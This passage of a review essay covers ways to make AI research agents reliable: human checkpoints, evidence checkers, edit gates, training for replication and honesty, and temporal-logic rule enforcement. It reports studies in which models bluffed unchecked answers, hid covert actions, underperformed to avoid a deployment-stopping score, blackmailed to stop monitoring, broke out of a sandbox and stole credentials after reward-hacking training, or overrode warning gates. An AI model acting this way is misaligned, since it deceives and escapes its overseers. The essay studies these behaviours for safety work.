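| Where a person steps in | Planned interventions | Valid papers, of 10 | Mean quality, 1–10 | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
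| Three fixed gates | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Before the experiments only | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| After the experiments only | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Six selected decisions | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Intervention at six selected decisions did best by a wide margin, ahead of both full autonomy and approval of every stage. The six include choosing the hypothesis, designing the experiment, analyzing the results and drafting the paper. (The paper's text counts 19 interventions in this mode and 29 in the every-stage mode, perhaps because the count includes extra pauses.) Early guidance alone made experiments more feasible but didn't keep the claims in check. Late guidance alone produced some of the strongest papers but couldn't make up for evidence missing from the experiments. Of the 13 runs without a valid paper, 11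 stopped at the drafting stage, where the system does not write a paper without usable measurements. The causes included missing software, datasets that wouldn't load and overambitious designs.

Approving every stage oddly did worse than intervening at six decisions, even though it includes the same six. Liu and colleagues suggest that approvals at unimportant stages add noise, but they also describe the every-stage mode as mostly approvals, whereas the six-decision mode supplied advice. On the cross-validation topic, the advice was to check that the methods gave different results, that the slowest one could finish within the time limit, and that the paper contained no claims absent from the logs. The paper's score rose from 4 to 8. The experiment therefore tests the type of intervention as much as the number.

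The researchers scripted the interventions in advance, so no people took part. The results show what good advice at the right moment can do, but not whether a busy supervisor would notice the problem and give that advice. Other evidence is even weaker. In *PaperClaw* (2026), one autonomous paper and one human-guided paper both scored 7.0, but they were on different topics and the judge was a Claude model. Another autonomous draft, which had no measured results, scored 3.0.

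### Checking whether evidence supports a claim

A check can also assess the quality of the evidence. In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for finished papers. It extracts the claims and sends each one to agents that examine the literature, the derivations, the code or the design of the experiments. Where possible, it also runs the paper's code. It labels each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified. The 300 test papers included 52 written by AI.

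The researchers used human annotations to measure false support, the share of flawed or questionable claims that the system labels as supported, and coverage, the share of sound claims that it labels as supported. The experimental design check tests whether comparisons are fair and whether each conclusion is backed by an experiment. Without this check, the system labeled more claims as supported, which raised false support from 6.8% to 12.7% and coverage from 77.6% to 80.2%.

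If an agent redoes everything the checker doesn't support, coverage minus false support equals d − f, the difference that determines a checkpoint's effect on the success rate. The table shows this difference for four versions of the system.

| Version | False support | Coverage | Difference (d − f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 6.8% | 77.6% | 70.8 points |
| Without the design check | 12.7% | 80.2% | 67.5 points |
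| A model applies the final rules | 12.4% | 80.9% | 68.5 points |
| Looser standard for support | 10.4% | 84.7% | 74.3 points |

By this measure, the design check adds only 3.3 points, and the looser standard is better than the one the researchers chose. But the measure counts missed flaws and false alarms equally. A team about to publish would probably accept more needless rework to avoid a false claim, so the design check is very valuable for that purpose.

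In the third row of the table, a model makes the final decision. In the full system, a model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, and a program then applies fixed rules to assign the label. When the researchers gave a model the same evidence and sufficiency judgments, along with the complete rules, it labeled nearly twice as many flawed claims "supported" as the full system did. Having the rules in its prompt evidently wasn't enough to make the model apply them reliably.

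*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result for an agent that tests computer systems for security holes. The researchers fixed the experiment's design before the first run. Removing the stage that verified and accepted findings made the agent's reports less precise. A model acting as verifier was enough to reproduce the whole benefit, while the fixed acceptance rules alone identified no false positives in 40 runs. The two studies are compatible if a workflow needs a model to judge the evidence and a program to apply the consequences consistently. The security experiment used one practice target, and searching for vulnerabilities is only loosely similar to research.

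Yue and colleagues also varied the questions their system used. On 60 papers, a fixed checklist gave 9.1% false support, compared with 7.2% for questions chosen to suit each paper's claims. The checklist also found fewer of the known problems, 70.4% instead of 77.0%. With more questions, the system found slightly more problems, but false support rose to 7.8%.

Running the code provides the most direct evidence, but it often isn't possible. Of 28 papers with code, 14 had at least one experiment that ran to completion, and only eight produced a result for the same dataset, metric and model as a claim in the paper. One of the papers described a program that generates city scenes from text. Yue and colleagues' system ran the program with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district" and found that it passed identical descriptions to the renderer both times. Both runs finished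 and produced images, so a check for output files would have missed the problem.

The human annotators started from claims the system had extracted, which may favour it, although they removed invalid claims and added missing ones. In a separate study, ten graduate students reviewed 36 papers. They found 9.4 known problems per paper in 25 minutes with the system's reports, compared with 5.6 in 96 minutes on their own. This kind of check might therefore be most useful as preparation for a human checkpoint.

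*NORA* (2026) describes an agent for spatial data science and reports what happened when parts of its workflow were removed. Scores became overconfident when the agent that did the work was no longer separate from the one that evaluated it. Without a written guide to spatial analysis, the agent stopped testing whether errors at neighbouring locations were related, and it split its data at random when it should have split them by location. The guide seems to have improved the science even though no check enforced it, while the scaffold's automatic hooks mainly helped with resuming and auditing the work. However, the comparison is largely descriptive.

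### Holding an action until the agent has looked

The best-controlled experiment on an external check comes from software repair. Coding agents often change a function before they have read the code that depends on it. In *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) placed a program between the agent and the code to prevent this. At the start of each task, a model lists what the agent should examine before it edits or submits anything. The program translates the list into specific files and functions and discards any items it can't check. It then follows the agent's log to track which of the remaining items the agent has examined.

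The agent can always read and search. If it tries to make an edit while relevant conditions are unmet, the program holds the edit and reports what is missing. This gate requires evidence specific to the task, whereas a gate on the order of tool calls might require only that the agent read something before editing. After three holds on the same target, the program allows the edit and records the unmet conditions.

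The experiment covered all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with hidden tests. In a simple scaffold, adding the layer raised the share of tasks solved from 56.2% to 68.0% for GPT-5-mini and from 75.8% to 80.6% for MiniMax-M2.5. The gains were similar in a commercial scaffold, at 10.4 and 5.0 percentage points respectively. In the simple scaffold, GPT-5-mini solved 68 tasks with the layer that it had failed without it, but failed nine that it had previously solved. The layer also reduced the amount of text the models processed by 1% to 12%, because agents spent less effort on unpromising changes.

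When the same models instead reviewed and revised their own finished repairs up to three times, their scores fell by 1.4 and 1.8 points. This fits the idea that a model tends to repeat its mistakes when it checks its own work, but self-review also came after the edit, while the other method intervened before it.

An ablation on 100 tasks tested guidance and enforcement separately. The agent solved 68 tasks with the full layer, 58 when the layer still showed the agent what was missing but no longer held any edits, and 63 when it held edits without giving continuous guidance. Replacing the structured conditions with a summary in ordinary language also gave 58. Enforcement seems to matter more than guidance, but with 100 tasks the five-task difference between them could easily be chance.

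The hidden tests make this result much more convincing than an audit that counts citations. But the layer can establish only that the agent opened the relevant code, not that the agent understood it. The same model also writes the conditions and does the repair, so the conditions may omit whatever the model overlooks. The method would be harder to apply to research, because no comparable tool lists all the ways a dataset might be misleading, as a program can list every function that calls another function.

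### Independent tests and the risk of paperwork

All of these experiments come from the teams that built the systems. Ding and colleagues found no research system based on language models in which outsiders had validated a check inside the workflow. Automated judges add more uncertainty. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, with a different model and scaffold, grade 30 papers by research agents, and it passed twice as many as the original judge. Both judges ranked the agents' developers in the same order, so such judges may be more reliable for comparing systems than for deciding whether a paper is sound.

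Checking that evidence exists is also much easier than checking that it is good. *ResearchLoop* prints the gate for its own main claim, that the protocol reduces unsupported claims. The gate requires a record of the runs, a file that fixes the baseline and a file of audit labels, but checks only that each exists. It would also have passed if the audit had found no reduction. The ledger has a status for contradicted claims, but this gate can't assign it, so someone has to read the files.

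Some designers acknowledge this limit. *XScientist* (Luo, 2026) distinguishes a record that links claims to evidence from one complete enough for someone to rerun the work, and adds that even the second doesn't show that anyone has rerun it. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that earned a strong score for its writing although it contained duplicate result files and lacked a necessary control. The system later blocked or downgraded several kinds of failure, including duplicate results and outdated numbers, but the paper doesn't claim that the system outperforms others.

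*ResearchLoop* warns that gates can turn into paperwork if they reward the volume of documentation over critical thinking. An agent can produce documents with almost no effort, so requiring another file might not slow it down or make it reconsider anything. Its supervisors, however, have more to read and may mistake a full ledger for a sound result. The system tries to limit the burden with templates and lighter gates for exploratory work, and the researchers needed less than five minutes to write the instructions for a task. They concede that a checklist or a fixed template for papers might be enough for some projects. Their study didn't test a plain checklist, so it can't show how much more the ledger and gates would help.

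## Experiments that train the agent to be reliable

A team can also make research more careful by training the model instead of changing the workflow. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* with Faraday, an agent that repeats experiments from published papers. Faraday runs on Qwen3.6-27B. It plans the experiments and interprets the results, but leaves the programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which uses the far larger GPT-5.5. Falck and colleagues see this as a step towards agents that can do long research projects without complex scaffolds.

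### Learning to replicate figures

In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and must reproduce it by running the experiment. The researchers made 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. They trained Faraday on 242 tasks from machine learning and tested it on 68 from papers that apply AI to other sciences. The agent has one hour on a seventh of a graphics processor, often far less than the original experiment needed, so it must scale the experiment down while still testing the same thing. These tasks are close to real research, although the question and the expected answer come from the paper.

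Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a grading rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. GPT-5.5 graded each run on five criteria: how closely the figure matched the original, how well the result supported the paper's claim, whether the experiment tested what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it acted with scientific integrity. GPT-5.5 had the original figure, the code and the full record of the run, and could rerun the code. The reward was the average of the five scores.

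The researchers trained the agent with a variant of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task, in this case eight. In the last stages, the judge graded each run three times to reduce noise and estimated how much each turn had contributed to the result. When the researchers instead gave every turn equal credit, training collapsed after about 50 steps.

Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. Its average on the test tasks was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. The untrained Qwen model, in the same scaffold and with the same coding tool, did worst of all the agents, so the training helped. The comparison with the two larger models isolates the effect of training less well, because they worked in their own scaffolds without a separate agent to direct them. But better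 prompting doesn't seem to explain the gap, since Claude rewrote GPT-5.5's prompt 24 times using the judge's feedback, with little effect.

### Was Faraday more scientific?

Falck and colleagues read the runs in which Faraday had its largest leads. They found that it more often implemented the mechanism under test and reproduced more of the original experiment. In one task, both Faraday and GPT-5.5 at first failed to train a neural network to produce precisely timed signals. Faraday's coding tool tried to set the network up by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. GPT-5.5, working alone, chose starting values that steered the network towards the desired behaviour, then selected a version that showed the right result.

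The scores are less impressive than these hand-picked cases. On the training tasks, Faraday led in experimental depth, support for the claim and visual match, but only equalled Claude in integrity and faithfulness to the paper's method. Faraday had also trained on this judge's scores, so it may have learned the judge's preferences along with good research practice.

Human experts partly confirmed the judge's verdicts. They ranked Faraday above both rivals in 29 of 41 blind comparisons. But the researchers had chosen only cases where the judge put Faraday at least 0.2 points ahead on a 0-to-1 scale, so the comparisons don't show what experts think of an average run. In a second study, experts compared runs that the rubric judge and a simpler judge had ranked differently. They agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be chance.

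Another test shows a problem with rewarding replication. Claude rewrote each of ten papers twice, once changing the data and once changing the claim, usually to its opposite. The judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 tasks. One altered paper claims that a correction step in Adam, a common training algorithm, is unnecessary, although the original found that it mattered. An agent that ran the experiment properly and found the same would presumably lose points for contradicting the altered paper. Falck and colleagues concede that they never validated the judge on such tasks, and that a larger collection would need judges that can recognise results that don't replicate.

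### How much scaffold remains

Faraday has no gates between stages, and its scaffold offers only five basic tools for running commands and handling files. But its prompts contain a good deal of procedure. They tell it to plan first, give the coding tool many small jobs, keep a write-up from early on, and record each change in a version history. They also forbid fabrication and tell the agent to keep working until it has finished the task. Training rewarded the results Faraday achieved under these written rules.

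The environment also prevents some errors. The figure is missing from the paper the agent receives, so the agent can't copy it, and a program limits the time for each coding request. The coding tool is a complete agent with its own scaffold. When the researchers trained the same Qwen model without this tool, the model did worse, even with twice as much time per task, and its training collapsed after about 300 steps.

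Much of the complexity has therefore moved from the agent's scaffold to its training. During training, the grader inspects the whole run, much as a strict gate might, but it doesn't run when someone gives Faraday a new question, so nothing stops a bad result from reaching the write-up. Falck and colleagues show that good hour-long replications don't require an elaborate workflow. Their evidence on longer work is thin. Faraday beat Claude on five of eight larger tasks, but each agent attempted each task only once, with up to eight hours per attempt.

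### Why grading only the report can reward bluffing

Faraday's judge read the full record, whereas a grader that sees only the paper can't tell a false claim from a true one. Suppose such a grader gives 1 point if the paper reports that its method beats the baseline and 0.6 if it doesn't, and the method wins half the time. An agent that runs the baseline and reports the result truthfully averages 0.8, while one that skips the run and always claims a win averages 1. Reinforcement learning will therefore favour the false claim, along with any careful-sounding description that makes it more convincing.

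If the grader inspects the log in a fraction c of cases and gives invented results zero, the false claim scores 1 − c on average. Honesty then leads to a higher score only if c is above 0.2. Even inspecting every log may not be enough if integrity is only one part of the score. Under Faraday's formula, a run with zero for integrity and 0.9 on the other four criteria would receive 0.72, unless the judge also lowered the other scores.

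Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when such rewards teach a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program checks this evidence. The reward for valid evidence is r, and the model succeeds with probability p. If it answers "correct", nothing checks the answer and it receives b, even when the function has a bug. On a buggy function, an honest attempt earns pr on average and a bluff earns b. To a first approximation, honesty therefore survives training if

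pr / b > 1

When p = 0.7, the reward for proving a bug must be at least 1.43 times the reward for an unchecked report of no bugs. A research agent faces a similar choice between demonstrating a flaw in its data and reporting that it found none.

The rule worked well across seven conditions with small models, covering logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. No run above the threshold collapsed to 20% honesty or less. Some runs slightly below it also avoided collapse, because the models learned to produce valid evidence before bluffing became dominant. When the researchers instead rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, every run below the threshold collapsed.

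A more exact version of the condition is

p̃r / b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards cases in which the model still gives both answers, and κ is the pull towards answering "correct" that comes from rewarding that answer on functions that really are correct. This pull is strong at first and weakens during training, so honesty can fall sharply before it recovers. A trainer who tests the model too early might abandon a good reward.

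Rewarding reported problems too heavily also causes errors. At pr/b = 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. A research agent trained this way might report flaws in sound work. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a high reward and reducing it once the model is good at finding evidence. In the harder logic puzzles, this kept honesty at 67% or more at a reward level where models trained at that level from the start ended at 47% or less. In an easier version of the puzzles, a simple classifier could still recover the right answer from the internal state of a model that had learned to bluff, so the model evidently still represented the answer but had stopped reporting it.

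### Training against covert actions

Some developers train honesty more directly. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a project with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers studied covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. An example would be leaving a failed experiment out of a paper to make a result look stronger.

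Deliberative alignment is a training method that starts with a set of written principles. Under these principles, the model must not take covert actions, must report violations, and must treat uncertain cases as violations. If it can't comply, it should refuse and tell a human. Researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read the principles and reason about them before acting. In new situations, the trained models quoted the principles in their reasoning and applied them, so the written rules had become part of a trained disposition.

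Other researchers independently built more than 180 test environments, grouped into 26 evaluations. In these, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. A separate test used conversations resembling ordinary use, including cases in which a model might claim to have finished work that it hadn't. Deception in that test fell by just over half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two tests measure different things, but the second is closer to an agent's report on its research.

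The trained models also recognised tests more often. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they added such thoughts. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests. OpenAI reports that rare but serious failures remained. Unlike Faraday's evaluation, the study tested for misconduct in tempting situations, but its main results are still average rates.

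### Training a model to report its own violations

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training that aims to expose bad behaviour rather than prevent it. After the model answers, it receives a further message requesting a confession. The model then lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader rewards the confession for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated can admit it without losing that reward.

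The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks outside its training that were designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure seems to count all cases, including those without a violation. If so, a model that broke an instruction in half of the cases would have left 8.8% of its violations unreported. As in the test for covert actions, the average is over difficult cases.

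In another experiment, a model was trained to write sentences of specified lengths, and a weak model that counted poorly graded both its answers and its confessions. The trained model learned to fool the grader by printing false word counts after its sentences. Yet its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, say this happened because telling the truth is easier. If a false confession fools the grader half the time, but the grader accepts an honest one more than half the time, an honest confession gets more reward on average. This is the same comparison as in Bottman and Oblomkov's rule, with equal rewards for both options.

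The argument works best when the model knows it cheated and can point to the evidence. A commenter on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that a confession reporting no problems can be as hard to check as the original work. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion. Kim's agents would have had nothing to confess because they believed the faulty crystal was a real discovery.

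Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made the model much more likely to say that it had failed an objective when it had misbehaved, and changed little when it had behaved well. Confessions appeared to get worse in one test, on deliberate underperformance. In that test, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but left out its motive, which was to avoid a score that would have stopped its deployment.

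Training a model to ignore malicious instructions can also make it ignore harmless ones. In an OpenAI experiment, this training reduced compliance with harmless system instructions from 97% to 4%, because the model learned to ignore any instruction that looked like a side task. A rule such as "log every use of the test data" could easily look like a side task, so a model trained this way might ignore the written safeguards in a research scaffold. Training the model to report its own misbehaviour avoided the problem.

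None of these honesty experiments tested projects lasting days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training this ability kept a model within its instructions for longer. The report gives no figures for the effect. Results also improved when OpenAI replayed earlier failures, but it had added a monitor that could pause the work, so the improvement can't be credited to training alone.

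### When learned reward hacking spreads

Training a model with flawed rewards can cause misbehaviour well beyond the cheating they reward. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model hints about how to cheat and trained it on coding tasks where cheating was possible. Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs* that models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and faked good behaviour. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheats, but the cheating doesn't lead to other kinds of misbehaviour.

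Stern prohibitions had the opposite effect, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. If a prompt forbids cheating but the grader rewards it, the model may learn to break rules in general. The same could happen to systems like Faraday, whose prompt forbids fabrication, if the judge often missed fabrications, but nothing in the published results suggests that this happened.

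Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. Models that learned to cheat also became more willing to act badly elsewhere, for example by blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system or framing a colleague. Inoculation prompting prevented this. The researchers then tried to get the same effect in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour.

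The documents seemed to work at first, as the model defended this view under direct questioning and in debate. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. A disposition that looks sound in tests may therefore fail to control what a model learns from later training, so developers would need to test a research agent again after each round of training.

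Other attempts have produced mixed results. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced part of the effect but found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. *Countdown-Code* (2026), however, found that cheating learned before reinforcement learning can increase during it and carry over to unfamiliar kinds of task. A model's size, its earlier training and the hints in its prompt probably all affect the risk.

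Models may also show warning signs before they cheat consistently. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that models first began to reason about the measured reward and how to exploit it, and that this reasoning predicted the onset and severity of cheating. The study covered only coding tasks with known exploits, so it doesn't show that a trainer could detect a research agent learning to write misleading papers.

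### Better averages and rare failures

An agent can improve on average and still fail badly in rare cases. Faraday's published score for each task is the mean of eight runs, which can hide a failed run. Seven runs at 0.9 and one at zero would average 0.79. Faraday had fewer low-scoring tasks than its rivals, which shows consistency across tasks but not how bad its worst individual run was.

Even a small failure rate also makes a failure likely over many runs. If every research run independently had o3's 0.4% chance of a covert action, a laboratory doing 500 runs would have an 87% chance of at least one. Researchers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000. Those runs would also have to resemble real use, because a failure rate can be very low in one setting and high in another.

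In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found such a pattern in a model they deliberately trained to cheat. They used reinforcement learning on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks.

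Yet the model appeared well behaved when no grader was evident, or when misconduct couldn't raise its score. Qi and colleagues found no research sabotage or self-preservation, and they warn that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly reveal the problem. A research agent often works towards a visible score, such as a benchmark result or an automated reviewer's rating, so tests of its honesty should include such a score and a way to raise it by cheating.

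## One set of rules, enforced at run time and trained into a model

Experiments usually test either a run-time check or a training method, and the two kinds of experiment rarely hold the agent to the same standard. AgentLTL is a 2026 language for writing rules about an agent's behaviour. Its developers used it both to block tool calls during a run and to reward a model during training. The rules cover which tools the agent calls, in what order, how often and with what inputs, but not whether its conclusions are sound.

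### Writing rules about order

AgentLTL builds on linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), describes temporal logic as the dominant specification language for verifying agents. In this notation, the rule that a research agent must search the literature before it answers is

¬answer W search

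The sign ¬ means "not". W, or "weak until", means that the first condition must hold until the second event occurs, or for the whole run if it never does. The agent therefore can't answer until it has searched. The rule that every search must eventually lead to a citation is

G(search → F cite)

G means "always" and F means "eventually", so the rule requires a citation at some point after every search. A single citation after the last search satisfies it for all the searches. A more precise version has to link each citation to its own search.

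*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds such links into a system that makes agents follow office manuals. For example, an agent must check the distance of a trip before booking it. The system tracks each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal. A research scaffold would need the same precision, because a baseline result on one dataset shouldn't count as support for a claim about another. AgentLTL can also express links of this kind, but its simplest ordering rule compares only the first use of each tool, so one early search would satisfy the rule for every later answer.

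### The compliance score

After a run, a program checks each rule against the log and calculates a score:

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules)

Suppose an agent must search before answering (weight 3), run the baseline exactly once (weight 2) and pass the right file name to the plotting tool (weight 1). If it breaks only the second rule, C = 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. Calculating C does not require a model to act as judge.

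The score depends heavily on the weights. In AgentLTL's experiments, a rule on the whole sequence of calls has weight 4 and a rule on the exact inputs of a call has weight 1. Rules on the order and number of calls make up about 73% of the total. One misplaced call can count twice, because it can break both the rule on the whole sequence and a rule on two particular calls. An average can also hide a serious violation. If the weight-1 rule in the example were "don't edit the scoring script", an agent that edited the script would still score 0.83.

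A model can score high on compliance and still get many answers wrong. Without enforcement, Qwen3-Next-80B had a mean compliance of 0.874 but answered 43% of tasks correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a compliance of 0.735 and answered 94% correctly.

### Which rules can be checked during a run

A gate can act on a violation only once the violation is certain. If the agent answers without having searched, no later search can fix this, so a monitor can immediately report a violation of the rule "search before answering". But the monitor can't report a violation of "every search is eventually cited" until the run ends, because the agent might still cite an uncited search in the next step. It can't confirm early that the agent has followed this rule either, because the agent might start another search.

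| Rule | Can a monitor refute it during the run? | Can a monitor confirm it during the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the held-out data | Yes | No |
| Search before answering | Yes | Yes |
| Run the baseline at some point | No | Yes |
| Every search is eventually cited | No | No |
| Cite every search within five steps | Yes | No |

The last row shows that adding a deadline to an open-ended rule makes it possible to tell when the agent has broken it, because five steps will have passed without the required action. But someone has to choose the deadline, and a short one might push the agent to cite a source before understanding it.

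A monitor can still give useful information about rules that remain open. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* proposed four verdicts: true, false, possibly true and possibly false. The verdict on the citation rule is "possibly false" while any search lacks its citation, and "possibly true" once every search so far has one. A scaffold could use "possibly false" to remind the agent of unfinished work, but that verdict couldn't justify blocking anything.

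AgentLTL uses the same language for run-time enforcement and for training, but the two don't cover the same rules. It checks open-ended rules, such as "every search is eventually cited", only after a run ends, so its gate can't enforce them. A training reward can include them because the trainer scores completed runs.

Anand and colleagues get around this by requiring the agent to call "done" to end a run. The program refuses that call while any duty is open, so finishing too early becomes an action that a gate can block. The refusal lapses after a set number of calls so that the agent can't get stuck. For a research agent, the rule would keep the project open until every search had its citation, though the agent could satisfy it by adding an irrelevant citation at the end.

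Their system also blocks calls that would make a later violation unavoidable. For example, an agent may be allowed to use the held-out data only once and required to evaluate its final method on them. If it evaluates an early draft of the method on the held-out data, it hasn't yet broken either rule, but it can no longer satisfy both. Anand and colleagues model the run as a game between the agent and its environment, which lets their program identify such calls.

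### Enforcing the rules on seven models

AgentLTL tested enforcement on twelve workflow templates. In one, the agent gets a list of numbers, sends each to one of two tools depending on whether it is even or odd, and combines the results with a third tool. The tools have names like "tool_a" and do integer arithmetic, such as multiplying a number by three and adding one. The prompt states every rule in the procedure. Correct runs take up to 50 tool calls.

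Seven models did 360 runs each in three settings. In the first, the program did not intervene. In the second, it blocked any call that broke a rule, warned the agent and let it try again. In the third, it blocked the call and allowed some retries, but ended the run after repeated violations. Each table cell gives mean compliance, then the share of correct answers.

| Model | No enforcement | Warning and retry | Termination after repeated violations |
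|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617, 33% | 0.717, 30% | 0.623, 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789, 51% | 0.961, 91% | 0.877, 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874, 43% | 0.829, 40% | 0.799, 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596, 56% | 0.867, 79% | 0.530, 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909, 99% | 0.896, 84% | 0.937, 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735, 94% | 0.823, 71% | 0.739, 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831, 83% | 0.891, 77% | 0.724, 60% |

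Warnings raised compliance in five of the seven models, most in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They lowered it slightly in the two that had followed the rules best without them. Before enforcement, most of the lost score came from calls in the wrong order. Models usually picked the right tool and gave it the right inputs.

With warnings, accuracy rose in only two of the seven models and fell in five, according to the developers' detailed results, although they write that warnings help most models on both compliance and accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell by 23 percentage points. Averaged over all seven models, compliance rose from 0.76 to 0.85, while accuracy rose only from 65% to 67%.

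DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been reaching right answers without following the required order, perhaps by making several calls at once when the procedure required one at a time. This is harmless with arithmetic tools, because the same input always gives the same output. Blocking those calls took away a method that worked, and the interruptions may themselves have caused mistakes. The developers concede that they can't yet explain when enforcement helps and when it hurts. In research, the order of steps sometimes matters even if every calculation is correct. For example, an agent that looks at held-out data before it fixes its method can no longer treat them as held out. In such cases, a team may reasonably accept lower accuracy in order to enforce a rule, but it should know that the rule has this effect.

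Termination gave the lowest accuracy in five models and the lowest compliance in three. Some of the lost compliance comes from the scoring, because a run that stops early never makes the remaining required calls, and each missing call can break a rule. Stopping a faulty run may still be right if the next action could do damage, which was not possible with these tools.

The warning setting is also weaker than a true gate. If the agent immediately repeats a blocked call with identical inputs, the program treats this as a deliberate override and lets the call through. The setting therefore falls between voluntary and enforced compliance, since the check always runs but the agent can overrule it. Agents overrode only about 2% of warnings, but an agent that drops a blocked call may not find a correct one. Gemma-4-26B triggered about 96,000 warnings about inputs and sequence in its 360 runs, and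 its compliance still reached only 0.717.

### Why other studies found fewer costs

Enforcement has looked better in tests based on customer service. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call while the model is still writing it and makes the model try again if the call would break a rule. On retail and airline tasks, this raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

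These results differ from AgentLTL's partly because the two studies define success differently. Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also complied with the policy, so a correct result reached by a forbidden route was already a failure before enforcement. AgentLTL's developers count correct answers however the agent reached them, so they could detect a loss of correct answers under enforcement. A study of research agents would need both measures.

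The tasks differ as well. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four small gates on airline bookings, where a forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong final state, so blocking it both enforces the rule and protects the result. The gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second experiment with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a single experiment.

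Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's gain came from one gate, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation and was right all 161 times it fired. Another gate was right only 5% of the time, but a team that measured only the combined effect would have kept both. Reddy and colleagues also found that gates added little in a retail test whose tools already rejected forbidden actions. Research agents mostly work through a code interpreter, which runs any valid script, so a gate can block many forbidden actions that the interpreter would allow, provided the rule can be checked from the call and the current files.

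Advice about the next step may matter too. When Anand and colleagues' program blocks a call, it quotes the rule and suggests a permitted call. In tests on one office manual, Gemma 4 completed 51% of tasks correctly in all five attempts without a guard, 28% with a separate model that only judged its calls, and 72% with their system. Agents that received no guidance often kept repeating blocked calls. This fits the software-repair results, in which enforcement and guidance worked best together.

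Gains were smaller for some stronger agents. On a retail manual, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 23% to 26%, well within the margin of error. The system also depends on translating the manual into logic correctly. Claude Opus 5 did the translation in the experiments, and weaker models were noticeably worse at it. Nothing guarantees that the formal rules match what the manual's writers meant. A laboratory's rules would probably be harder to translate than a travel policy, because terms such as "adequate control" have no fixed test.

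### Training on the same rules

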